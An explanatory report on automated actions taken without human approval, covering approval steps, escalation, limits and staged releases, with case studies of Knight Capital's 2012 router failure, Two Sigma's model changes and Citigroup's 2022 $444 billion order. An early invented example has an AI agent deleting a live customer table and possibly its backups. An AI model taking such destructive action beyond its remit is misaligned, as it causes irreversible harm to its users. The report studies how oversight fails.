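# AI Actions Without Human Approval in Trading, Publishing and Software Deployment

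## What an approval step is and what happens without one

In an approval step, a proposed action waits until a person accepts or rejects it. Such steps are common in human work. A senior trader countersigns a large order, an editor reads a story before it runs, and a programmer asks a colleague to check new code. Automation makes the step easy to leave out, because a program that can work out a trade can usually send it too. The same is true of AI agents, which are AI systems that can act through software tools as well as answer questions. An agent that can suggest deleting a file can also delete it if it has the right permissions.

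Some systems that act without human approval are conventional software rather than AI in today's sense, such as the order router behind the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012. These older cases still matter because official investigators documented them step by step.

### From recommendation to execution

Most automated actions pass through similar stages. Software reads data, makes a recommendation and turns it into a command. Another system accepts the command, and the effects reach people who had no part in the decision. Three invented examples show at which stages a person could review the action.

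A pension fund's program reads the day's prices and calculates that the fund should sell 20,000 shares in a company. It sends the order to the exchange, where a buyer takes the shares within a second. A trader could read the order before the program sends it. After the sale, the trader can only buy the shares back at the new price or ask for a cancellation.

A news site's software might summarize a court report in a headline that gets the verdict backwards, then put it on the front page and send it to readers' phones. An approval step would let an editor check the headline before it is published. Without that step, the editor can only correct it afterwards, and some readers will never see the correction.

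A company asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent concludes that nobody uses a table of customer records and issues a command to delete it from the live database. An engineer who reads the command before it runs can stop it. Once the table is gone, the engineer needs a recent backup to restore it, and the agent may also have deleted the backups to save space.

### Five kinds of check

An approval step requires a person to approve an AI's action before it happens. If the reviewer does nothing, the action does not happen. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, describes agent products in which the agent pauses before any potentially consequential action and asks for explicit confirmation. It also describes a selective version, called escalation, in which the agent works alone until it meets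 a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and only then passes the action to a person.

With notice and a chance to undo, the system instead acts first and then informs someone, and the action stands unless that person undoes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log of everything the agent has done, with an undo button beside each reversible entry, and regular snapshots of documents and code. For an email that has already been sent, it suggests only a follow-up message.

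An automatic limit is a rule in software that stops an action above a set size, rate or total, with no person involved at that moment. A trading firm might cap the value of a single order. According to Zhou and colleagues, developers of agents cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time. A hard block is a limit that the person at the keyboard cannot override, while a soft block is a warning that the person can click past.

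Staged release, which engineers also call canarying, means putting a change into use for a small share of systems or users first, and widening it only if nothing goes wrong. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large online services, gives the example of a faulty new version that fails on 20 percent of requests. If the company releases it to everyone, a fifth of all requests fail, but if only 5 percent of traffic goes to the new version, 1 percent fail. A 1 percent error rate is hard to see on a graph of the whole service, so engineers have to measure the two versions separately and compare them. The trial also has to run long enough, and on enough traffic, to be representative.

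The remaining kind is review afterwards, where someone reads the log the next morning or at the end of the week. The reviewer can't fix a bad trade by then unless it is reversible, but can correct the system before it repeats the mistake.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of these checks often use two phrases. A human "in the loop" must approve an action, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop the system. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), an essay critical of how loosely people use such terms, the loop was originally an engineering diagram of a sensor feeding a controller that drives a machine, to which the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues added a person. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means only sending them news, without expecting them to act. A company can therefore truthfully claim to have a human in the loop when it only keeps someone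 informed.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a stricter test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution, which makes the person a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces results by default but the person can prevent, change or override them, a role Baum and Laux compare to a switch. They illustrate the difference with two neighbouring levels on a well-known scale of automation. On level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while on level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The levels are only a small step apart on the scale, but if the reviewer is at lunch, an order waits for approval on level 5 and goes out without review on level 6.

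A person on the loop can watch in real time, review logs later, or set boundaries in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it, although a person can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Similarly, in much automated trading, a person can limit the size of an order in advance but can't inspect it in the milliseconds before it is sent.

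A person can meet this test and still do the job badly, because the test concerns only their position. Someone whose signature is required counts as being in the loop even if they never read the page. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give two reasons why approval becomes routine: approval fatigue, the tendency to accept requests unread after many harmless ones, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own checking.

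### Why organisations leave the step out

The most obvious reason to skip approval is speed. A price can move while a trader reads the order, and a news site that waits for an editor may publish after its competitors. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

Human approval is harder to maintain when an AI agent takes many actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how customers use its Claude models as agents, reports that humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls (single uses of a software tool) on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Ideally, human involvement would increase with complexity. Anthropic's likely explanation for the drop is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

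A company may also see little reason to buy a program if it has to pay someone to watch everything the program does. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats this as a basic design constraint, since continuous human intervention would cancel the efficiency gains of automation.

A good record may be the most persuasive reason to remove an approval step, because after months of harmless approvals the check seems unnecessary. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted humans in the loop at the start in the energy industry, but expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already behave this way with automatic approval, which lets them give permission once for a whole class of future actions. Newer users use full automatic approval in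 roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure is over 40 percent.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching the agent, rather than as people giving up on oversight, because experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. That interpretation seems fair, but an interruption cannot prevent what the agent has already done. A good record is also weaker evidence than it feels. If one action in a thousand is disastrous, the chance of seeing 200 actions in a row without a disaster is still about 82 percent.

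It is hard to say how often the approval step is missing in practice. Anthropic found that 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in only 36 percent of a public collection of instructions for running coding agents, mostly where actions were destructive, financial, external or on live systems. The figures measure different things, and a human can be in the loop "in some way" through much less than an approval step. Claude also made Anthropic's classifications, and for privacy reasons nobody could check the underlying data by hand.

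### How the harm adds up

A simple formula helps in comparing the checks:

harm = (actions per minute × minutes until stopped × loss per action) − the reversible part

In an invented case, a brokerage installs a new version of its trading program, and a mistake in the code sends out 40 wrong orders a minute, each losing $500. An employee notices after 15 minutes and uses the kill switch, a control that immediately stops the system's actions. By then the program has sent 600 orders and lost $300,000. The brokerage reverses a fifth of that, leaving a loss of $240,000. In the table below, only the check varies.

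| Check (invented example) | Wrong orders sent | Loss | Loss after reversing one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee stops the program after 15 minutes | 600 | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Employee stops the program after 3 minutes | 120 | $60,000 | $48,000 |
| Automatic limit of 50 orders in total | 50 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Staged release to 5% of orders, stopped after 15 minutes | 30 | $15,000 | $12,000 |
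| Approval step, reviewer accepts an order every 10 seconds without reading, stopped after 15 minutes | 90 | $45,000 | $36,000 |
| Approval step, reviewer rejects the first order and stops the program | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Monitoring reduces the loss only by cutting the number of minutes a fault runs. Better alarms save this brokerage $192,000, but they cannot bring the loss to zero, because some wrong orders have already gone out by the time an alarm can detect them. How long a fault runs also depends on how noticeable it is. Google Cloud points out that a bad software release that breaks a large share of requests shows up quickly, while one that fails only for users changing a particular setting is much harder to notice.

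An approval step can prevent even the first loss, provided that the reviewer recognises the order as wrong. Even the careless reviewer in the table helps by slowing the program down. A standing permission would remove both the check and the delay. But at ten seconds an order, the brokerage would need about seven people approving orders without a pause every day, even when nothing goes wrong.

The formula is crude. Wrong orders can push the price against the firm and make later ones cost more, and a false headline about a named person has no obvious price. The formula is also little help in judging speed of response when a single action does all the damage, such as deleting a database or placing an order with three extra zeros. By the time anyone looks, there is nothing left to stop, so monitoring is almost useless. The outcome then depends on whether a check came beforehand and how much of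 the action can be reversed.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) formally defines an action as reversible if some second action returns the world to its earlier state, and irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three practical requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to restore that state without needing anyone else. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

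The share sale fails this test because the buyer now owns the shares. The headline fails because people have read it, and deleting it does not make them forget. The customer table might pass if the engineer has access to a complete backup, but restoring it can cause other damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored files from snapshots taken before an agent's edit, they recovered the original text but erased legitimate changes that someone else had made since.

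When an action can't be fully reversed, compensation such as a refund or a printed correction may still make up for some, but not all, of the harm. An "undo" command can also be misleading. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) advises describing undo by its consequences, since reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a release that customers have already downloaded.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic gave emailing a customer as the typical example and estimated that such actions made up 0.8 percent of those in its data, which is still 8,000 in every million. Waghmare and Sufi placed 115 of the 536 agent tools they catalogued, or 21.5 percent, in their least reversible class, but they counted available tools, not how often agents use them. Both numbers are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the catalogue, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed,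 only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original ones, and 67 of the others were more pessimistic. This uncertainty matters for any policy that reserves approval for irreversible actions, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends for agents, because someone must first decide which actions are irreversible.

### One cause among several

The missing reviewer was only one of several causes of the invented brokerage's loss. A programmer wrote the faulty code, and the tests did not catch it. Somebody released it to every order at once with no cap on the total, and the employee on duty took 15 minutes to notice. A reviewer might have prevented the loss, but so might better testing, and a 50-order limit would have prevented most of it at far lower cost. The documented cases in trading, publishing and software deployment provide evidence on how much the missing human check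 mattered.

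## Knight Capital's order router, 2012

Knight Capital was a US trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its computer systems sent millions of orders that no customer had placed, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure step by step. It is the order that settled the case brought against Knight by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

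### A reused flag and a misplaced counter

Knight's order router, SMARS, took a customer's order, known as the parent order, and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. A parent order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten child orders of 100. The router needed a reliable way to tell when the parent order was complete, or it would keep sending child orders.

An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares bought or sold and stop the child orders once the total matched the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence to use it in another application, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. Power Peg could no longer stop its child orders, but this did no harm as long as the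 function stayed off.

In 2012 Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part in the New York Stock Exchange's Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders that was about to open. The new code used a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which function handles it. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on an older function, Power Peg, and intended to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. A "yes" would start the new function on servers with the new code but Power Peg on any server with the old code, so the plan was safe only if the new code reached every server.

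### The eighth server

Knight began installing the new code on the router's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work. Knight had no written procedure for installing code on this router, although other groups at the firm had procedures for their own systems.

Installing the code over several days, as in a staged release, gave Knight little protection because the exchange's program did not open until 1 August. Before then, the new code presumably had no real orders of this kind to handle. The eighth server would have seemed to work normally until the first order with the flag arrived.

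Knight had one more chance to find the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August. At about 8:01 that morning, orders meant for pre-market trading began to trigger automatic e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of these to a group of employees before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who knew the router might have investigated why a function abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by making these messages part of its monitoring.

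### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks (a long position). In the other 74, it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later.

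The trades also moved prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. Some investors got worse prices than they would have without Knight's orders, and some got better ones.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the "33 Account", an internal account that held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

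In the terms of the previous section, these people were on the loop, but Knight had given them no procedure for an incident like this one. The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the old version is a common remedy when a system fails on the day new software goes into use. But customers' orders were still arriving with the flag, and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those seven servers too, which spread the fault from one server to all eight. The SEC found that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

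Knight had to trade again to get rid of the positions. The firm first put its loss at $440 million, as Popper (2012) reported in the New York Times the next day, and the SEC later put it at over $460 million. Knight Capital Group's annual report, *Form 10-K*, shows a pre-tax loss of $536.7 million for 2012, after earnings of $187.1 million in 2011. By July 2013 the firm had merged with a competitor, GETCO.

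### Why nobody could approve the orders

The figures below are estimates of how fast the router was working, averaged over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds. They come from simple arithmetic on the SEC's totals and do not appear in its order.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executions per second | 4 million ÷ 2,700 | about 1,500 |
| Executions per customer order | 4 million ÷ 212 | about 19,000 |
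| Growth of positions per second | ($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 | about $2.5 million |
| Loss per minute | $460 million ÷ 45 | about $10 million |
| Loss per execution | $460 million ÷ 4 million | about $115 |

No person could have approved each trade at that speed. If each execution counts as one order and a reviewer takes ten seconds per order, Knight would have needed about 15,000 reviewers working at once. They would probably have approved most of the orders anyway. The average execution was for about 100 shares, and a single order of that size would not have looked wrong, so the mistake was visible only in the total.

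An approval step for the customers' orders would have been practical but useless. One person could have reviewed 212 of them in about 35 minutes, at roughly ten seconds each, but the fault arose later, inside the router. The orders themselves were genuine, and a careful reviewer would have accepted every one.

An automatic limit could have worked at the router's speed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the total positions in the 33 Account, but had not linked it to the system that sent orders, so exceeding the limit did not stop them. If positions grew by $2.5 million a second, the account would have reached a linked limit in about one second.

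That estimate assumes steady growth, which is unlikely. Positions probably grew more slowly while only one server was faulty and faster after the failed repair. But even at a hundredth of the average rate, the account would have reached $2 million in less than a minute and a half. A real limit would also have overshot somewhat, because some orders would already have been on their way to the exchanges and slow data would have delayed the cutoff. A pessimistic assumption is that the limit would have stopped the router only once positions reached $100 million. Knight would then have lost about $7 million, if it had lost the same share of their value, about 7 percent, as it did on the full amount.

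Knight already used such a control elsewhere. The SEC noted that certain strategies in one of Knight's trading groups shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC had foreseen this kind of accident. In November 2010 it adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that repeatedly places 1,000 orders a second. If the average order is for 300 shares at $20 a share, and nobody detects the problem for two minutes, the algorithm will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

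The rule requires two financial checks just before an order leaves the firm. According to its official text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance
- reject orders that appear to be mistakes, because their price or size is out of range (singly or over a short period) or because they look like duplicates

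The SEC explained that these controls have to be automated and have to count orders when a firm enters them rather than after they are executed, since a firm can take on a great deal of risk before the reports of its trades come back. Knight's position limits, where it had them, did not count outstanding orders.

With limited exceptions, the controls must also be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so that a customer cannot loosen them. For the customer, such a limit is a hard block, unlike the soft blocks involved in Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion order in 2022.

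The rule leaves little room for human approval of individual orders. SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that manual checks are enough only when people handle an order entirely by hand, for example when a broker on the exchange floor takes it by telephone and writes it on a paper ticket. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the check must be automatic. A firm also may not let a forbidden order through and then try to cancel it quickly.

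After a limit blocks an order, people at the firm may still raise the limit if appropriate, provided they follow the firm's supervisory procedures and record their reasons. This is more manageable than approving orders one by one, because a person makes a single decision about the total while the orders above the limit wait.

Knight broke the rule in several ways, according to the SEC:

| Requirement | What the SEC found at Knight |
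|---|---|
| Reject orders that exceed capital thresholds | No firm-wide threshold that could automatically stop orders |
| Reject mistaken or duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached the router, but inadequate checks on what left it |
| Manage the other risks of market access | Inadequate procedures for installing code, for old code left on servers and for responding to incidents |
| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete and partly inaccurate document |
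| Review the controls regularly | Reviews that did not consider whether the router might malfunction |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance each year | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, rather than that its controls complied |

The router had one price control, which kept orders within 9.5 percent of the best price on the market. It did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and intended for the opening auction, which included the 212 customer orders. A simpler control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have shown an obvious mismatch, since there were about 19,000 trades for each customer order.

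The certificate is a small example of an approval that failed to catch an error. The chief executive signed it in March 2012 without noticing that the wording was wrong. He had already received a report, signed by eight senior employees, that contained a similar mistake. All of them believed Knight was complying with the rule.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the case as the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

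### The human check that was possible

Nobody could have reviewed the orders, but a second technician could easily have checked the installation, with several days to look at eight servers. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident.

A technician reviewing the deployment could have found the problem by checking that each server had the right version of the code. Reading and approving the code would not have revealed it, because the new code worked correctly on seven servers. Rules that require a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted code have the same limitation, since good code can still cause damage if someone installs it badly. A short program could also have compared the eight servers, though somebody would still have had to run it and act on the result.

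Double-checking the servers would have protected Knight only against mistakes in installing code. The linked limit would have let some wrong trades through, but it does not depend on anyone predicting the cause.

Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, after using test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate prices automatically, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Comparing software versions across servers would not have prevented this. A general limit on the firm's exposure might have reduced the loss, depending on where Knight set it. Knight instead changed the system concerned and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow because Knight had not asked whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from any system.

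The market access rule describes financial thresholds in some detail but does not specifically require a second person to check new software. To fault Knight for lacking such a check, the SEC relied on the general duty to manage the risks of market access. WilmerHale observed that these findings resembled Regulation SCI, a separate set of requirements for developing and testing critical market systems that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted.

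### Moving the check from the order to the deployment

When software acts thousands of times a second, a person's last good chance to prevent a mistake is usually before the software starts running. People therefore check the software before deployment, when a firm puts new or changed software into use, instead of checking each order. One decision about whether a new version is ready can affect millions of orders, and the person making it can take an hour or a day.

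The CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post from a professional body for investment managers, makes a similar argument about AI agents that adjust portfolios on their own. It says the critical decision is now the design of the system, including its limits and escalation rules, rather than the trade. It recommends that firms approve those limits as formally as they approve investment policy, and says no single team should be able to quietly increase an agent's autonomy.

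One difficulty with this argument is that software is harder to review than a single trade in known circumstances, because the reviewer has to judge how it will behave in circumstances that have not yet occurred. The danger at Knight built up over nine years. The firm left old code in place in 2003, moved the counter in 2005 and reused the flag in 2012, and each step could have seemed harmless on its own. A reviewer in 2012 might well not have known that the counter no longer worked, but checking that all eight servers had the new code would have been enough. Deployment review seems most reliable for questions that have a definite answer, like that one. An automatic limit is a better defence against faults that nobody has thought to look for.

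### Changes to live models at Two Sigma

Moving the human check to deployment works only if every change to the software has to go through it. The SEC later brought a case against Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that uses computer models to predict how securities will perform and decide what to buy and sell for clients. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that Two Sigma had settled charges of failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its models, along with related compliance and supervision failures. The firm agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, which also covered a separate violation of whistleblower protections. It had voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation.

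The SEC announced a complaint against Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma employee, in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). According to the complaint, Wu secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023, making them effectively copy the forecasts of the firm's other models, and told Two Sigma that their forecasts were unique. The SEC alleges that he earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result, while certain clients suffered at least $165 million in harm. Federal prosecutors in New York announced criminal charges the same day. The allegations against Wu are separate from the firm's settlement.

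Two Sigma employees had recognised vulnerabilities in certain models by March 2019, more than two and a half years before the first alleged change. The changes alleged in the complaint span about 21 months, although the CFA Institute post gives the impression that a researcher altered live models for nearly four years.

The harm built up far more slowly than at Knight, and an automatic limit would have been less likely to catch it. The alleged changes caused Two Sigma to trade in different amounts, concentrations and frequencies from those it intended, but an unintended trade can still be of a normal size. Requiring a second person to approve every change to a live model would have been a more direct safeguard. That person would have had to compare the altered model's forecasts with those of the other models rather than accept the developer's own description of the change, because the SEC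 alleges that Wu's descriptions were false. The firm would also have had to block each change to a live model until that comparison was complete.

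## Citigroup's $444 billion order, 2022

A person approved Citigroup's order, whereas nobody reviewed the Knight Capital router's orders before they reached the market. On 2 May 2022, a trader in Citigroup's London trading business entered a basket of share sales, checked its size on the screen, dismissed a window of warnings and clicked OK on a final confirmation. The basket was worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the $58 million Citigroup had meant to sell. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of European shares and lost $48 million.

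Two British regulators fined the firm, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, in May 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the morning almost minute by minute.

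### A number in the wrong field

A client had asked to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares around the world. The trade would expose Citigroup to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to offset part of that risk by selling European shares. The trader planned to start with a $58 million basket, which is a group of orders in many stocks sent together.

A spreadsheet tool that could have calculated the basket was unavailable that morning. The trader instead used the desk's order management system, PTE, which had one field for a basket's value in dollars and another for its quantity in units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so PTE created a basket of 349 stocks in 13 countries, worth about $444 billion.

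The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's total value. PTE calculated that value by multiplying the number of units by the previous day's closing price, but the price feed was down, so PTE used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. The trader did not check other fields on the same screen that showed the correct total. A blank field or an error message would have been much safer.

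### 711 warnings in one window

At 08:56 PTE opened a "Trade Limit Warning" window with 711 messages in a single list, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and PTE did not require the trader to scroll through the rest. The window had two buttons, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader clicked the second without scrolling through the list.

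The limits behind these warnings were as follows.

| Limit in PTE | Type | Threshold in London | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each order in the basket | Hard | $2 billion | Cancelled the largest orders |
| Number of shares in each order | Hard | 200 million | Cancelled orders above the limit |
| Value of each order in the basket | Soft | $50 million | Trader overrode it |
| Order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | Soft | 30 percent | Trader overrode it |
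| Value of the whole basket | Soft | $100 million | Trader overrode it |
| Value of the whole basket | Hard | None | No such limit to apply |

The warning about the whole basket was the most useful, because the basket was 4,440 times its limit. But PTE lacked the market data to calculate the total, so the warning showed only that the value "cannot be found". According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the warning was also at the bottom of the list.

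Reading 711 messages at two seconds each would take almost 24 minutes. The first orders reached Citigroup's trading algorithm at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on this window and the final confirmation combined.

Traders on this desk were used to seeing the warning window. In November 2020, one of them closed it while sending a $12.5 million basket of orders. The window correctly warned that PTE would put price limits on some of the orders, which it did because of a mistaken software change. The trader noticed only when the orders were slow to trade, and said afterwards that the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. This looks like approval fatigue, which researchers have also studied in experiments.

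In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks (warnings) in PTE and another system. They warned that mistaken orders might get through and disrupt the market.

### What the final confirmation showed

After the trader overrode the warnings, PTE opened a last window, "Final Trade Confirmation", which showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The mistake was visible in these figures, but the trader clicked OK.

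Neither regulator explains why. The most likely reason is that the trader had just seen the expected 58 million on the previous screen and thought the size was settled. The window also required only a click, so the trader could confirm the total without comparing it with the intended one.

No order could leave PTE without the trader's click, so a human did approve this one. But the trader was reviewing their own work and brought the same mistaken belief to every check. A colleague who knew only that the desk wanted to sell $58 million could have found the error by reading one number. For a basket this large, waiting a minute for that colleague would have done little harm.

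### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

Published accounts give several figures for what Citigroup "sent on" because the orders passed through two systems. PTE sent them to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system, which ran its own checks before trading. The figures below come from the FCA.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PTE creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in PTE cancel some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
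| PTE sends the rest to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart refuses some on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading algorithm receives the rest | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspends some during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Orders worth $196 billion left PTE, and $189 billion of that reached the algorithm. CitiSmart refused the other seven orders, worth $7 billion, because of missing data and markets that were closed for the holiday. An FCA press release says that controls blocked $255 billion, which combines the $248 billion stopped in PTE with the $7 billion CitiSmart refused.

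Automatic checks stopped about 94 percent of the basket's value in all. The choice of algorithm also helped, because it left time for a person to step in. The algorithm aimed for the volume-weighted average price and was designed to cut each order into small pieces and sell them over the rest of the day. It still sold fast enough to do damage, averaging about $1.7 million of shares a second in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the basket.

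The sales coincided with a brief fall in several European markets. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 percent below its previous close.

One of CitiSmart's controls suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. In March 2020 Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 percent to 15 percent because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and it did not review the change until after the incident. At 15 percent the control stopped only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The regulators concluded that at 5 percent it would have reduced the amount sold.

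### The hard block New York already had

The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022, but the firm had never added it to London's version of PTE. With that limit in place, PTE would have cancelled all 349 orders before any reached the market.

The existing hard block of $2 billion per order was a poor substitute. The $444 billion was spread over 349 stocks, an average of about $1.3 billion each, so most of the orders passed. The limit was roughly 12,000 times the average order of about $166,000 in the $58 million basket that the trader intended. As at Knight, a check on individual orders missed much of an error that was obvious in the total.

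Citigroup had another hard block, which cancelled orders larger than 95 percent of a stock's average daily trading. It applied to orders going directly to an exchange or an outside broker, but not to those going to Citigroup's own algorithms. The FCA found that this block would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had applied to them.

After the loss, Citigroup cut the limit per order from $2 billion to $250 million within three days and added both missing hard blocks in London within eleven. A $4 billion limit still leaves room for large mistakes. A basket of $3.9 billion would be 67 times what the trader intended, yet its average order would be only about $11 million, well below the new limit per order. The daily trading limit might catch some of those orders, but the main defence would still be a soft block, which works only if the trader reads it.

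### Monitors who missed the alerts

Two Citigroup teams should have noticed the orders while they were being executed. The first, the Algorithmic Service Desk, was on scheduled leave, and at 08:48 it had handed its work to another desk that normally monitored clients' orders. Eight minutes later, CitiSmart produced 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each incoming order above $25 million. The monitoring system showed that these orders all came from a single desk and trader, but the covering desk did not act on the alerts.

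The people on that desk were busy with clients who wanted to know why the market was falling. They called other trading desks and read newswires to find the cause, and did not at first connect the fall to an order from their own firm. The Algorithmic Service Desk was understaffed even on normal days, and one job had been unfilled for a year.

The second team watched for disorderly markets through a system whose filter removed 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, including those covering most of the value involved. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. It got no answer and followed up four hours later.

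The trader found the error by chance. At 09:07 they opened a risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. They expected a long position of $1.075 billion but saw a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. They went back to PTE, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

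The same trader had missed a far larger discrepancy in the confirmation window. One difference is that they opened the risk system to check a particular number, and were checking someone else's work. When the confirmation window appeared, they thought they had finished their task and only had to get past the window. One case can't prove that this difference was the reason, but it suggests that approval steps should require reviewers to state what they expect before seeing the answer.

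About three and a half minutes passed between the trader opening the risk system and the cancellation. If the algorithm sold at an even pace, it sold about a quarter of the $1.4 billion in that time.

An earlier incident at Citigroup shows another way monitoring can fail. In January 2021 staff switched off a check that duplicated one in another system, and a software bug also disabled several other controls, including one against duplicate orders. In May of that year the firm sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in one stock, more than a million in total. The exchange noticed first. Citigroup's monitors did not detect the problem because the control that should have alerted them had been off for four months. An alert should therefore not depend entirely on the control whose failure it is meant to detect.

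### The fines and the rules behind them

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member Tom Ogg advised the PRA, described the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

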